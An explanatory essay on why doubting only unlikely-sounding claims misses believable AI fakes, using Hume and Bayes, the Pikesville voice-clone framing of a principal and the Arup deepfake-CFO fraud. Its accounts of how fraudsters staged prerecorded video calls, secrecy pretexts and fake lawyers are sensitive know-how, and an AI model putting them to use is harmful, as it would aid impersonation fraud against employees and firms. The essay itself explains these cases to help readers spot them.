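# Believable fakes: why judging claims by plausibility misses mundane synthetic fabrications

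## What does it mean to doubt a claim because it sounds unlikely?

A synthetic fabrication, or fake for short, is audio, video, an image or text that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that nobody said or that never happened. Many people guard against fakes the way they guard against tall stories, by doubting content that sounds strange and not questioning the rest. This habit is centuries older than AI and has good arguments behind it, but it leads people to overlook fakes that sound ordinary.

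On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into a Ukraine 24 television broadcast and ran messages on its news ticker in President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's name, urging Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. In a deepfake (an AI-made video of a real person) that appeared the same day, he seemed to make the same appeal. Zelenskyy debunked the video very quickly and Ukrainians ridiculed it, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank.

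When an accounts clerk gets a message asking, in head office's name, for a transfer to a supplier, with bank details attached, nothing about it seems absurd. Clerks get such messages every week, and almost all of them are genuine. A criminal who forges one only needs the clerk to follow the usual routine. The engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million this way.

The difference is plausibility, meaning how likely the content seems to a particular audience before that audience weighs the recording or message itself. A surrender was implausible to Ukrainians in March 2022, while a transfer is plausible to the clerk. Plausibility-based skepticism is the habit of doubting a claim in proportion to how unlikely its content sounds. Letting likely-sounding claims pass is as much a part of the habit, though it gets less attention.

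The Zelenskyy clip is only weak evidence that the habit works. Its picture and sound were poor, which even a viewer who thought surrender quite possible might have noticed. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the deepfake "wasn't convincing" and that Zelenskyy could reply quickly. The strange content, poor quality and quick denial all worked against the video, and one case cannot show how much each mattered.

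### Hume and the greater miracle

The classic defence of doubting claims because they sound unlikely comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles*, a chapter first published in 1748. Hume starts from the principle that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. People trust witnesses, he argues, only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. But they also rely on experience to judge what usually happens. When a witness reports something rare, these two kinds of experience conflict, and belief in the report should shrink as the event becomes more unusual. The Roman proverb "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato" expresses the same doubt.

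The extreme case is a man who says he saw someone rise from the dead. Hume compares the chance that it happened with the chance that the man is lying or was fooled, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle. He therefore accepts testimony of a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

Hume also considered who was making the claim. He thought testimony was suspect when witnesses contradict each other, are few in number, have doubtful character, or have an interest in what they affirm. These reasons apply even when the event itself is ordinary. His example is marriage rumors in the country and provincial towns, where two young people of equal condition need only meet twice before the whole neighborhood has them marrying. Such a report is plausible, but Hume says sensible people ignore it until better evidence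 confirms it, because everyone knows how much people enjoy spreading this kind of news. People who judge a claim only by its plausibility consider how likely the event is, as Hume did, but not why someone would report it.

The modern shorthand for this doubt is the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the saying from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized it in 1979 while discussing levitation, astral projection and alien visits, back through the sociologist Marcello Truzzi and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to Hume. Deming reads Hume as calling a claim extraordinary only if a mass of existing observations directly contradicts it, and he accepts that definition. He objects that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so people now use the saying to dismiss whatever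 is new or unpopular. He also cites Goertzel and Goertzel's remark that scientists do not ask enough of ordinary claims.

### The same idea in odds

Hume had no arithmetic for his weighing of one improbability against another. His contemporary Thomas Bayes was developing one, and Bayes' rule is now the standard way to do it. Take the odds that a claim is true before looking at a given piece of evidence. These are the prior odds, and the prior probability is the same quantity written as a share instead of a ratio. Then ask how much more often that evidence would turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. This number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds after counting the evidence:

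posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it doesn't change the odds, however impressive it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives an exact reading of the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, in which a claim that starts with very low odds needs a very large likelihood ratio to overcome them.

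In an example Laplace gave in 1814, an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten says it is white. The prior odds on white are 1 to 999. The witness would say "white" nine times in ten if the ball were white and one time in ten if it were black, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The posterior odds are 9 to 999, or 1 to 111. Although she is right nine times in ten in general, this report is almost certainly false. If the urn had held one white ball and one black, the same report would have made the odds 9 to 1 in favour of white.

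This puts numbers on Hume's shrinking belief, though they support less than Hume wanted. *Hume's Abject Failure*, by the philosopher of science John Earman, separates two conclusions a reader might draw from Hume. The first, which is correct, is that for any witness who can err or lie, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word alone. The second is that some stories are so improbable that no possible witness could make them credible, which is false unless the prior probability is exactly zero. If the witness at the urn were wrong only once in 100,000 times, her report of a white ball would make the odds about 100 to 1 that the ball was white.

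### Likely to whom?

People assign different prior odds to the same claim. Earman reprints John Locke's story of a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam about Holland. The king believed him until he said that in cold weather the water there sometimes grew so hard that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the strange things he heard until then because the ambassador seemed a sober, fair man, but now he was sure the ambassador was lying.

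Hume gives a similar example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and says that the prince "reasoned justly". The prince had never seen water freeze and judged the reports by his own experience, but he was wrong. A person can apply the rule correctly and still reject a true claim if their experience is a poor sample of the world. Deming notes that Truzzi conceded this point about his own version of the saying, acknowledging that how much a strange event surprises us depends on our experience and background.

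The surrender video reached both kinds of audience. Ukrainians mocked it, but DFRLab found that some commenters in Russia thought Zelenskyy had posted it in desperation and then changed his mind. DFRLab does not say how many. Hume described this pattern when he wrote that a story everybody rejects where it started may "pass for certain at a thousand miles distance", where people cannot easily get better information. The distance need not be geographical. A clip of a manager abusing her staff may seem absurd to a deputy who has shared an office with her for ten years, but it may be exactly what a stranger with a low opinion of managers would expect.

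Even one person can arrive at different odds for the same message, depending on what he compares it with. A doctor weighing a possible diagnosis starts from how common the disorder is among similar patients, and has to decide which patients count as similar. The clerk has to make the same kind of choice. Forgeries are rare among all messages that appear to come from head office, but presumably less rare among those that ask for an urgent transfer to an account the company has never paid before. A quick sense that the request "sounds normal" will usually rest on the wider group.

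### Believable, and costly if believed

How believable a fabrication is and how much harm it does if believed are separate questions. The word "extraordinary" makes them easy to confuse because it can mean either surprising or momentous. Sagan discussed the claim that razor blades stay sharp longer inside a pyramid, which is very hard to believe but does little harm to anyone who believes it. Hume's marriage rumour is easy to believe and also usually does little harm. The surrender video was hard for Ukrainians to believe, but the consequences would have been enormous if soldiers had acted on it. The transfer request is mundane and believable, and it can empty an account.

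People also tend to treat shocking content as unlikely. A recording of someone saying something vile is shocking whoever the speaker is, but whether it sounds unlikely depends on what listeners already think of that speaker or of people in that job. A fake recording of a school principal in Maryland was scandalous, and many people who heard it believed it.

Bayes' rule gives a degree of belief in a claim, but it doesn't determine whether the claim is worth checking. Suppose a clerk handles 500 payment requests a year, and one is a $1 million forgery with nothing in the message to give it away. The odds that any given request is genuine are 499 to 1. On the information available, the clerk is right to believe each one, including the forgery. But paying them all without checking costs the company an average of $2,000 per request, more than the price of a phone call to verify it. A very probable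 claim can still be worth checking when a mistake would be expensive, and someone who asks only whether the claim sounds likely will overlook that cost.

### When doubting the strange works

Doubting a claim because it sounds unlikely is a good policy when false claims tend to be stranger than true ones, as they are in Laplace's urn. Over a thousand draws, the witness will correctly report a white ball about once and falsely report one about a hundred times. She will report black about 900 times and almost never be wrong. A listener who doubts "white" and accepts "black" will therefore be wrong about once in a thousand draws, so in this case it is sound both to doubt unlikely claims and to accept likely ones.

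Laplace worked out a companion case in which the policy fails. The urn now holds tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the same witness announces that someone has drawn number 79. The prior odds are 1 to 999, as for the white ball. But when the witness errs, she has 999 wrong numbers to choose from. If she has no reason to prefer one over another, she will wrongly name 79 only about once in ten thousand draws. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9,000, and the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of her report. Her mistakes are spread over the numbers just as the true results are, so the long odds against 79 are no reason to doubt her.

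Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's work, had lotteries in mind when he argued against Hume that improbability alone does not weaken honest testimony. Earman shows that Price was right about the lottery case but wrong about the urn case, and concludes that the answer for reports of miracles depends on the details of each case.

Hume gave a reason to think that his own subject resembled the urn. He wrote that people enjoy surprise and wonder, so they love to hear of marvels and love even more to pass them on, as travellers do with stories of sea monsters. People who lie to amaze an audience will therefore tend to tell unlikely stories, and the same presumably goes for hoaxers who want attention online. But a criminal who forges a payment request wants to avoid attention, so he chooses content that sounds like every other request that week. Laplace had seen this difficulty in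 his lottery example, where the witness's report becomes much less credible once she has bet on number 79.

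## Why did people believe the fake recording of a school principal?

In the winter of 2023 Dazhon Darien ran the sports programme at Pikesville High School, in a suburb of Baltimore, Maryland. The principal, Eric Eiswert, was looking into a payment of $1,916 that Darien had put through the school payroll. Like Laplace's witness after her bet, Darien had something to gain from telling a particular story about Eiswert, whether or not it was true.

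The money had gone to Darien's roommate, who coached basketball at the school, supposedly for helping with the girls' soccer team. *Welcome to Fakesville* (Kushner, 2024) reports that neither the players nor the other coaches had seen the roommate with the team. Darien told Eiswert the payment was a mistake. The two had clashed before, when Darien tried to fire another coach without consulting anyone. Eiswert had also talked to Darien about not renewing his contract.

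### From the payroll to the courtroom

*‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) summarises the account a prosecutor later gave in court of what Darien did next. He searched the web for voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a voice from a sample, and bought a subscription to a website that offers it. For the sample, he uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023.

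On the evening of 16 January 2024, three staff members, including Darien, received an email from a stranger with the clip attached. The Baltimore Banner, citing police charging documents, reports that one of the teachers forwarded it to the press, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a pupil she expected to spread it quickly. On 17 January, an Instagram account that covers crime in Baltimore posted it to about 240,000 followers.

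In the recording, which lasts less than a minute, a man who sounds like Eiswert rants about "ungrateful Black kids" who can't pass tests, staff who should never have been hired and complaints from Jews in the community. By five that afternoon DeRay McKesson, a former pupil at the school and an early supporter of Black Lives Matter, had shared it with about 900,000 followers on X. One copy was on its way to two million views within hours, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

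Death threats against Eiswert and his family began the same day, and police posted officers at his home. The school district put him on leave. Angry callers swamped the school's front desk. Teachers who believed the clip was real worried that someone had hidden recorders around the building, and one person started taking sensitive calls in a parked car.

Eiswert told a detective that evening that the conversation had never happened, and he named Darien as the likely culprit. The vice-principal, whom he was supposedly talking to in the clip, also told the detective that it had never happened. The authorities still took more than three months to clear Eiswert in public.

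The forensic evidence built up slowly. Scientific American's *AI Audio Deepfakes Are Quickly Outpacing Detection*, published the week after the post, interviewed Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley. He thought AI had probably generated the clip but was not certain, and he had found signs of splicing at five points. In March The Baltimore Banner asked two more specialists. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo ran the clip through five detection methods. Four rated it AI-generated with 99% confidence, and the fifth with 74%. Ben Colman, who heads the detection firm Reality Defender, pointed to very short, sudden silences in the clip.

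The police consulted the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, whose team also noticed the silent gaps. A microphone leaves faint electrical noise on any recording, Kushner explains, and in places this one had none. The speaker also never seemed to pause for breath. The centre's director, Catalin Grigoras, concluded that someone had added background noise afterwards for realism. The forger had apparently realised that a clean recording would look suspicious, but the added noise only partly hid the problem.

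Detectives found the forger by more ordinary means, using Google's records to connect the email account to Darien's phone number and to an internet address linked to one of his relatives. Police arrested him at Baltimore's airport on 25 April 2024 and announced that the recording was a fake. The evidence about the cloning website came later because police needed nine months to get into his phone.

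On 28 April 2025, as part of a deal, Darien entered an Alford plea to one charge of disrupting school operations. A defendant who makes this plea concedes that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt, and the court sentences him as a convicted man. The judge sentenced Darien to four months in jail, where the maximum for the offence is six months. According to Newsday, the original charges had included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness.

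Eiswert had by then sued the school district, Darien and several colleagues. According to K-12 Dive, he claimed that the district did nothing to correct the record even after his union told it that forensic experts had found the recording fraudulent. The Baltimore Banner reports that the parties settled in the autumn of 2025, and that the terms were not in the court records or disclosed by the district. Eiswert now runs a middle school elsewhere in the county.

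### What made the clip believable

The clip sounded like a secret recording, and people know that pupils and parents make these to catch teachers behaving badly. Kushner mentions a mother in Australia who exposed an abusive teacher by sewing a small recorder into her five-year-old's hair tie. Listeners who assumed a hidden phone could also explain details that would otherwise seem odd, such as the lack of video, the missing start of the conversation and the anonymous source. The lack of video also helped the forger because, as the BBC points out, there were no stiff movements to notice.

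The speaker also names members of staff and complains about getting pupils to meet "grade-level expectations", a phrase common among people who work in American schools. Inside knowledge like this is normally good evidence that a recording is genuine, because a stranger would not have it. Its likelihood ratio is high if only strangers could have forged the recording, but falls to about 1 if the forger might be a colleague, who would have the same knowledge.

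Darien also included a threat against himself. The speaker promises that "one way or another" he will get rid of an employee called DJ, which was Darien's nickname. Anyone at the school who heard this would have counted Darien among the victims.

The rant also touched on a real problem. Kushner reports that 80% of Pikesville's white pupils were proficient in tenth-grade English the previous year, compared with only 40% of its Black pupils, so a listener could take the clip as a principal's ugly reaction to that gap. According to the Baltimore Jewish Times, the Instagram caption alleged that people had accused Eiswert of similar behaviour before. Danita Tolson, who led the county's NAACP chapter, told The Baltimore Banner that she was "disappointed but not surprised". Her chapter had heard of discrimination in the county's schools, including at least one incident at Pikesville High. All of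 this made it more credible that some principal in the county might talk this way, but it was much weaker evidence about Eiswert himself.

Alfie Malone, a Black podcaster and part-time postman who lives in Baltimore, told the BBC that the biggest reason people believed the clip was that it felt true. When he heard the speaker call Black pupils lazy, it reminded him of slurs and discrimination he had faced at school and at work. Before sharing the clip, he also looked up genuine recordings of Eiswert on social media and found that the voice matched.

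Many careful people would have made the same check, and a few years earlier it would have been a reasonable test. It can catch a human impersonator who sounds slightly off. But a voice clone is made from recordings of the real person, so it will match them too. The check made Malone more confident, even though a good clone would also have passed it.

McKesson had more to judge by than Malone, because Eiswert had once taught him social studies. He wrote that he was "in no way surprised" by the comments and called on the district to fire Eiswert immediately and the state to permanently revoke his licences. His post gave no reason for believing the clip except his lack of surprise, though he may have had others from his school days. TAG24's *Fake Maryland school principal racist audio stokes AI alarm* reports that when the charges became public, he conceded that the clip had fooled him.

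Nobody has tested which of these features made people believe the recording. Malone was describing his own reaction, but the importance of the jargon and the staff names is a reporter's sensible judgement after the event. Most people who heard the clip online had never heard of Pikesville High and could not have known whether the names were real. For them the details could only make the clip seem more precise, and a cruder fake might have spread just as far. The details probably mattered most to the staff and pupils, who could recognise the names.

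### Shocking words in an ordinary setting

This fake was only partly mundane. The rant was vile, and people reacted to it as out of the ordinary. Johnny Olszewski, the head of the county government, said he was shocked, and the superintendent of schools, Myriam Rogers, called the remarks "deeply disturbing".

Shock sometimes led to doubt, as plausibility-based skepticism would predict. Cindy Sexton, president of the county's teachers' association, remembered wondering as she listened whether the recording was real. But the teacher who forwarded the email told the detective she was so shocked that she sent it to the NAACP, although the police said she also had a poor relationship with Eiswert.

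Apart from the slurs, the recording was mundane. A tired principal sits in an office and complains to his deputy about test scores, weak staff and parents who call to object. Many people have heard a manager talk like that in private, and the forger only had to add the bigotry. The Pikesville case is therefore better evidence about plausible fakes than about mundane ones. Listeners could believe the recording without finding the words ordinary, as long as they thought a man in Eiswert's position was likely to say them in private, and many already thought so.

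### When the truth sounds like an excuse

Billy Burke, who led the union for the county's school administrators, said from the beginning that the clip was AI-generated. Kristen Griffith, the reporter who called the union for a response, told the BBC that she had not heard that explanation before. When she published the union's claim, many readers saw it as an attempt to dodge responsibility and grew angrier.

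Those readers were wrong, but they reasoned much as Hume recommended. They could believe that somebody had recorded a man in authority saying something racist in private, or that somebody had used AI to clone the voice of a suburban school principal and frame him. By January 2024 most people knew of many cases like the first and none like the second. Even Scott Shellenberger, the chief prosecutor for Baltimore County, said after the arrest that it was one of the first such cases his office could find anywhere in the country. A listener who followed Hume and rejected the less likely story could easily have decided against Eiswert.

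His denial could do little to change that, because guilty people deny things too. Suppose that every framed principal would deny that such a clip was real, and that nine in ten guilty principals would as well. Someone who put the odds of guilt at 9 to 1 before hearing the denial should then still put them at about 8 to 1 afterwards.

Blaming AI did not help Eiswert either. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told The Baltimore Banner in January that he had seen chief executives and public officials use AI as a scapegoat for things they were accused of saying. The advantage a guilty person gains by calling a genuine recording fake is known as the liar's dividend, and other people's use of it made Eiswert's denial harder to believe. Forno also said that a forgery would be easy to make and that people should not jump to conclusions.

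The school district tried to leave the question open. Rogers said that it could not confirm the recording and had started an investigation, but the same message described the remarks as offensive statements about pupils and staff. When a reporter asked in April why the district had taken three months to vindicate Eiswert, she said that it had asked everyone not to rush to judgment. It had, but by condemning the remarks and sending Eiswert home, it probably gave most parents the impression that he had made them.

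### The colleagues who did not believe it

Some of Eiswert's former colleagues did not believe the recording, and told The Baltimore Banner in March that he would never say such things. They were also judging by plausibility, but they started from what they knew of him, and they were right. Their example is a fair point in favor of judging claims this way.

Knowing Eiswert did not reliably protect people from the fake. Current and former pupils told the newspaper or posted on social media that the words were his, and teachers at his school acted as though the recording was authentic. No one counted how many of his acquaintances believed the recording and how many doubted it. His former colleagues' confidence in him would also have misled them if the clip had been real, since people are often sure that a friend could not have done something he did.

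Burke had reasons besides character to doubt the recording. In January he noted that only one voice could be heard in what should have been a conversation. Lake's *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language* reports that he gave CNN a fuller list in April. Schools are noisy, he said, but the recording had no background sound. The words also sounded scripted to him, because they would disgrace the speaker, insult the community and somehow protect the people they mentioned.

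That last remark answers Hume's question about gossip, which was why anyone would tell the story. It also reverses the meaning of the line about DJ. Most listeners would have heard a bigot threatening an employee, but Burke saw an employee who would be hard to fire once the clip was out. Burke was paid to defend Eiswert, so he was not neutral, and he made the point about the script only after police had confirmed the forgery. But the union did test its belief. *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats* (Banerji, 2024) reports that the union hired AI experts, had Eiswert take a polygraph test and passed the results to the police.

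### The principal with the machine gun

An earlier fake of a principal seems at first to be the opposite case. In February 2023 three pupils at Carmel High School, north of New York City, made videos of John Piscitella, the principal of a nearby middle school. In one, a voice dubbed over real footage delivers a 37-second racist tirade, which ends with Piscitella apparently hoping that someone will shoot Black pupils and announcing that he is bringing his machine gun to school. The pupils also made a similar video of an official of the county sheriff's office.

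The content may have been so absurd that nobody believed it. VICE News and local reporters quote many furious parents, none of whom accuses Piscitella. The parents were afraid of the teenagers who had made the videos. *Parents, Students Denounce Hate at Carmel Schools* (Crocco, 2023) describes a school board meeting with almost two hours of public comment, where speakers demanded that the district expel the pupils and the police arrest them.

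But hardly any of these parents had a chance to be fooled. Someone reported the videos to the district on 12 February. The next day, the district wrote to parents that three high school pupils had created videos of staff making inappropriate comments, according to Best Life's *Students Created Deepfake Video of Principal Making Profane Rant*. By then the videos were offline, and most parents never saw them in full. They learned at the same time that the videos existed and that pupils had made them.

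The original audience may also have been tiny. According to the sheriff, as reported in *Sheriff* (Crocco, 2023), the pupils were trying to be funny and make money from a home-made combat game set in the school. He said they sent the videos to a chat group of 19 people and put only a page for the game online, though VICE News and others describe the videos as TikTok posts. Nobody seems to have asked the first viewers what they thought.

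So the Carmel case cannot show that implausible content protects people, because it differs from Pikesville in too many other ways. The makers were teenagers with a video game, while the Pikesville recording was made by a colleague with a grievance, and the Carmel district exposed the fake within days. If Piscitella's employers had spent three months saying that they could not confirm the recording, some parents might well have wondered whether it was real.

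The Carmel case shows that a fake can do harm even when nobody believes it. Parents thought the pupils themselves might carry out the threat. Some later learned that there was a handgun in at least one of the pupils' homes, although the sheriff's investigation concluded that the pupils had no access to firearms. Several said they would have kept their children at home if the district had told them what was in the videos.

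### Angry at something that never happened

The correction reached people in Pikesville late, and it never reached some of them. Months after the arrest, Malone told the BBC that he had spoken that day to a friend who still thought the clip was real. In August 2024, Kushner found that many of the posts calling for Eiswert's removal were still online, including McKesson's.

Other people knew the recording was fake, but this changed their reactions less than one might expect. In the same month, a woman called Sharon, who was visiting the house opposite the school, talked to the BBC's reporter as though Eiswert had said everything in the recording. She described Pikesville as a Jewish neighbourhood and said that when one person talks like that, others join in. When her husband reminded her that the recording was fake, she agreed that she had found out later but said she was still angry.

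The reporter, who covers misinformation, had often heard people say that even if a story isn't real, it shows what they think the other side thinks. That attitude is hard to correct because the person has already stopped claiming that the story is true. Sharon's fear of antisemitism did not depend on Eiswert, so proof of his innocence gave her no reason to drop it. A few interviews in one suburb cannot show whether such reactions are common. That is a question for the experiments on what effects remain after people learn that a video is fake.

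Malone felt sorry for Eiswert and worried that the hoax would make it easier to dismiss real accounts of racism. Jan Marshall Alexander, the judge who sentenced Darien, is also Black and raised the same concern in court. Alexander said that Eiswert clearly had not made the recording, but that a good part of the community would look at him differently anyway.

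## How did a fake finance chief get HK$200 million out of Arup?

In mid-January 2024, around the time people first received the Pikesville clip by email, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message in the name of the company's chief financial officer in Britain. Unlike the Pikesville forgery, which needed an audience, this fraud needed one person who could make payments, and it was more likely to succeed the fewer other people heard of it.

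Arup is a London engineering firm with more than 18,000 staff, whose projects include the Sydney Opera House. Hong Kong police did not name it when they told reporters about the case in early February. The Financial Times named it in May, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*, and Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, in the construction magazine ENR, reports that the firm would not confirm the size of the loss. Almost all public information about the method comes from the police.

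### A week in January

The main official account is *LCQ9*, a written reply from Hong Kong's security secretary to the Legislative Council in June 2024. According to the reply, the fraud began with a phishing email, in which the sender pretends to be someone trusted in order to get money or information. The sender posed as the chief financial officer and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions.

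The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting*, based on the police briefing, adds that the sender had called the meeting an "encrypted trading meeting" and that four to six other people were due to attend. On screen, the employee recognised staff from the head office's finance department.

None of them was really on the call. Police believe that the criminals had downloaded video and audio of the real people, used AI to add new speech, and played the result as if it were live. The employee spoke only to give a brief self-introduction when asked. The fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, told the employee to move money to various accounts, and then ended the call on a pretext.

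More payment orders arrived by instant message. The Standard reported that the employee made 15 transfers to five accounts at local banks within a week. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. The employee discovered the fraud only by contacting head office. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press, and were still investigating in June.

Reports differ on where the footage came from. According to Hong Kong Free Press, police told reporters that it came from YouTube, whereas RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that the criminals used genuine past online conferences. Anyone could have downloaded those if they were public webinars, but if they were internal meetings, the criminals must have had some access to Arup's files, and Arup says that nobody compromised its systems.

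Reports also differ on how many people the criminals fooled. RTHK describes one clerk, alone on a call with fakes. But The Standard reports that the criminals also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to reach other Hong Kong staff, some of whom believed them, and Kong, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, writes of employees in the plural. If so, the clerk could have checked with a colleague who had also been fooled. The one-to-one calls are also hard to explain if the criminals could only play recordings. They may have prepared more footage or altered a live speaker's face, but the police accounts don't make clear which.

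### The doubt that gave way

CNN's *Finance Worker Pays Out $25 Million After Video Call with Deepfake 'CFO'* (2024) cites Baron Chan, the police officer who briefed reporters, as saying that the employee was suspicious at first because the message mentioned a secret transaction. The employee correctly suspected a phishing email, but the doubts faded after the video meeting because the other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues.

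The employee noticed something odd at the first message, which is a problem for the view that believable fakes succeed because nothing about them seems odd. The employee then behaved well by the ordinary standards of plausibility-based skepticism, since an unlikely claim calls for strong evidence and a meeting with several familiar colleagues looked like strong evidence.

The employee gave the meeting too much weight as evidence that the request was genuine. Suppose the employee first thought the message nine times as likely to be a fraud as to be genuine, and that a real finance chief would certainly hold such a meeting. If only one fraudster in a thousand could stage one, the likelihood ratio is 1,000, and the odds become about 111 to 1 that the request is genuine. But if half of the fraudsters who send such messages can stage one, the ratio is only 2, and fraud is still four and a half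 times as likely as a genuine request.

These figures are invented, but most people in January 2024 would have found something like the first set sensible. Even the police were surprised. Chan told reporters that earlier scams of this kind had mostly used one-to-one video calls, and that people would now have to be careful in large meetings too.

The number of faces on the screen probably helped the criminals. Hume trusted a report less when few witnesses supported it, and this call had several apparent witnesses, none of whom objected to the finance chief's request. Had they been real, each would have been a separate reason for confidence, because a fraudster would have had to corrupt them one by one. But the same criminals had made all of them, so together they provided no more evidence than one witness.

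Like Alfie Malone with the Pikesville clip, the employee was briefly cautious, then settled the doubt by judging whether the voices and faces matched the real people.

The evidence that the employee was suspicious at first is thin. It comes from Chan's summary of what the police had learned, presumably from the employee, who had just lost HK$200 million of the firm's money and had good reason to recall being careful. The government's reply in June does not mention any early suspicion. If the employee never doubted the message, Arup is a simpler example of a request that nobody questioned because it sounded normal.

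### How routine was the request?

Parts of the request were routine. Finance chiefs tell finance staff to make payments, and the money went to banks in the same city, which may have looked less alarming than a transfer abroad. An article on the World Economic Forum's website calls the payment "seemingly routine". But HK$200 million in a week is a lot of money, though without knowing what the employee normally handled, it is hard to judge how much the 15 payments would have stood out.

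The secrecy was not routine, and many finance staff know it as a warning sign. The criminals could presumably have left it out, and it nearly made the fraud fail. But it was also useful to them, and that may have outweighed the risk.

A firm about to buy a competitor will tell the few people working on the deal to keep quiet, so a confidential transaction is unusual for a clerk but not absurd. Once the employee accepted that this was such a deal, the secrecy explained other oddities, such as a finance chief in Britain writing directly to a clerk in Hong Kong. It also gave the employee a reason not to mention the payments to anyone outside the deal. An outsider would not have seen the reassuring faces and would have heard only about a secret deal and a series of large transfers.

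The criminals also had to hide the fact that a recording can't answer questions, so they chose a kind of meeting in which a junior employee would hardly ask any. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police's cybercrime bureau, told reporters that subordinates generally do not interrupt their superiors, and that fraudsters pretend to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their orders, so the victim has no chance to ask for clarification. The self-introduction probably helped too, because it would have made the call feel live and the recording only needed to include a pause for it.

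Ordinary office manners explained why nobody on the screen talked to the employee, just as the idea of a hidden phone had explained the gaps in the Pikesville clip. The request was partly strange, and the employee apparently noticed, but the meeting that removed those doubts was ordinary throughout.

### What Arup made of it

Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, calls the case "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’*. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up money or access. Greig says the criminals compromised no systems and affected no data. He considers "deepfake" a glamorous word for someone successfully pretending to be somebody else, a crime he thinks is as old as written history.

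Nothing in the police account contradicts him, though Arup has an interest in reassuring clients that its systems were safe. He is also right that the approach was old. Criminals were posing as executives by email, a fraud known as business email compromise, long before they could copy a face.

Yet if Baron Chan's account is correct, the old method did not work on this employee, who was suspicious of the email. Without the meeting, the fraud might well have ended there. The technology added what looked like confirmation, just when the employee wanted it.

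Out of curiosity, Greig tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took him about 45 minutes, and the result was not very convincing. That is consistent with the criminals' decision to prepare their footage in advance. Recorded video gave them time to get the faces and voices right, but they could not use it to hold a conversation. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so later criminals may be able to fake a live conversation convincingly.

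Greig concluded that people have to start questioning what they see. Michael Kwok, who chairs Arup's East Asia business, told staff in an internal memo seen by CNN (2024) that they had a duty to stay alert to scammers' techniques. This is reasonable advice, but the employee in January had apparently spotted one of those techniques and still paid.

### Within days, another fake boss

The trick worked again in Hong Kong despite the publicity. On 20 May 2024, three days after Prakash (2024) retold the Arup story in Fortune in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, an employee of a multinational trading company in the city received a WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer at head office in Britain. In a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes, the fake boss told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million to a local account.

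According to the Hong Kong government, police believed that this criminal had also altered public videos and played them during the meeting. The fraud resembles the Arup case closely enough to suggest a copycat or the same group, though police had not said who was behind either one. The reply does not indicate whether the second employee had doubts, and it mentions no fake colleagues on the call, so a single fake superior may have been enough to deceive the employee.

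### A lawyer to back up the boss

A much larger set of cases became public on 5 November 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. It accuses them of helping to take more than $129 million from companies around the world by imitating executives with AI. The US Department of Justice announced the charges in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, a change of wording that Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) attributes to an order from President Trump.

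These are allegations. Police in Spain and Britain had arrested the men between June and September, and extradition requests were still pending when prosecutors announced the charges. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment, and it was not clear whether Hazan had a lawyer.

The Associated Press report *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (ABC News, 2026) describes the method that prosecutors allege. The group often wrote to someone in a company's accounting department, posing as the chief executive and asking for help with a confidential financial transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The false executive then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. A member of the group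 played the lawyer and gave instructions for wiring the money.

The lawyer served the same purpose as the fake colleagues at Arup but was easier to fake. To fake a colleague, a criminal has to match a face and voice that the victim knows. An accounts clerk has probably never spoken to a partner at an international law firm, so the criminal only has to talk like one. Prosecutors say that Soall mostly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

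The employee learned almost nothing by ringing the lawyer, because the lawyer's details came from the person whose identity was in question. The call must still have felt like a way of checking the story. But an impostor's accomplice would confirm the deal as readily as a real chief executive's lawyer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however professional the lawyer sounds.

The lawyer could also make secrecy seem respectable, since people expect lawyers to insist on it. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* that Soall's script was designed to convince victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. If that is true, the group gave its victims a second person to confirm the story and tried to keep them from consulting anyone it did not control. A colleague might have known that the chief executive was on holiday, or said that the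 story sounded odd.

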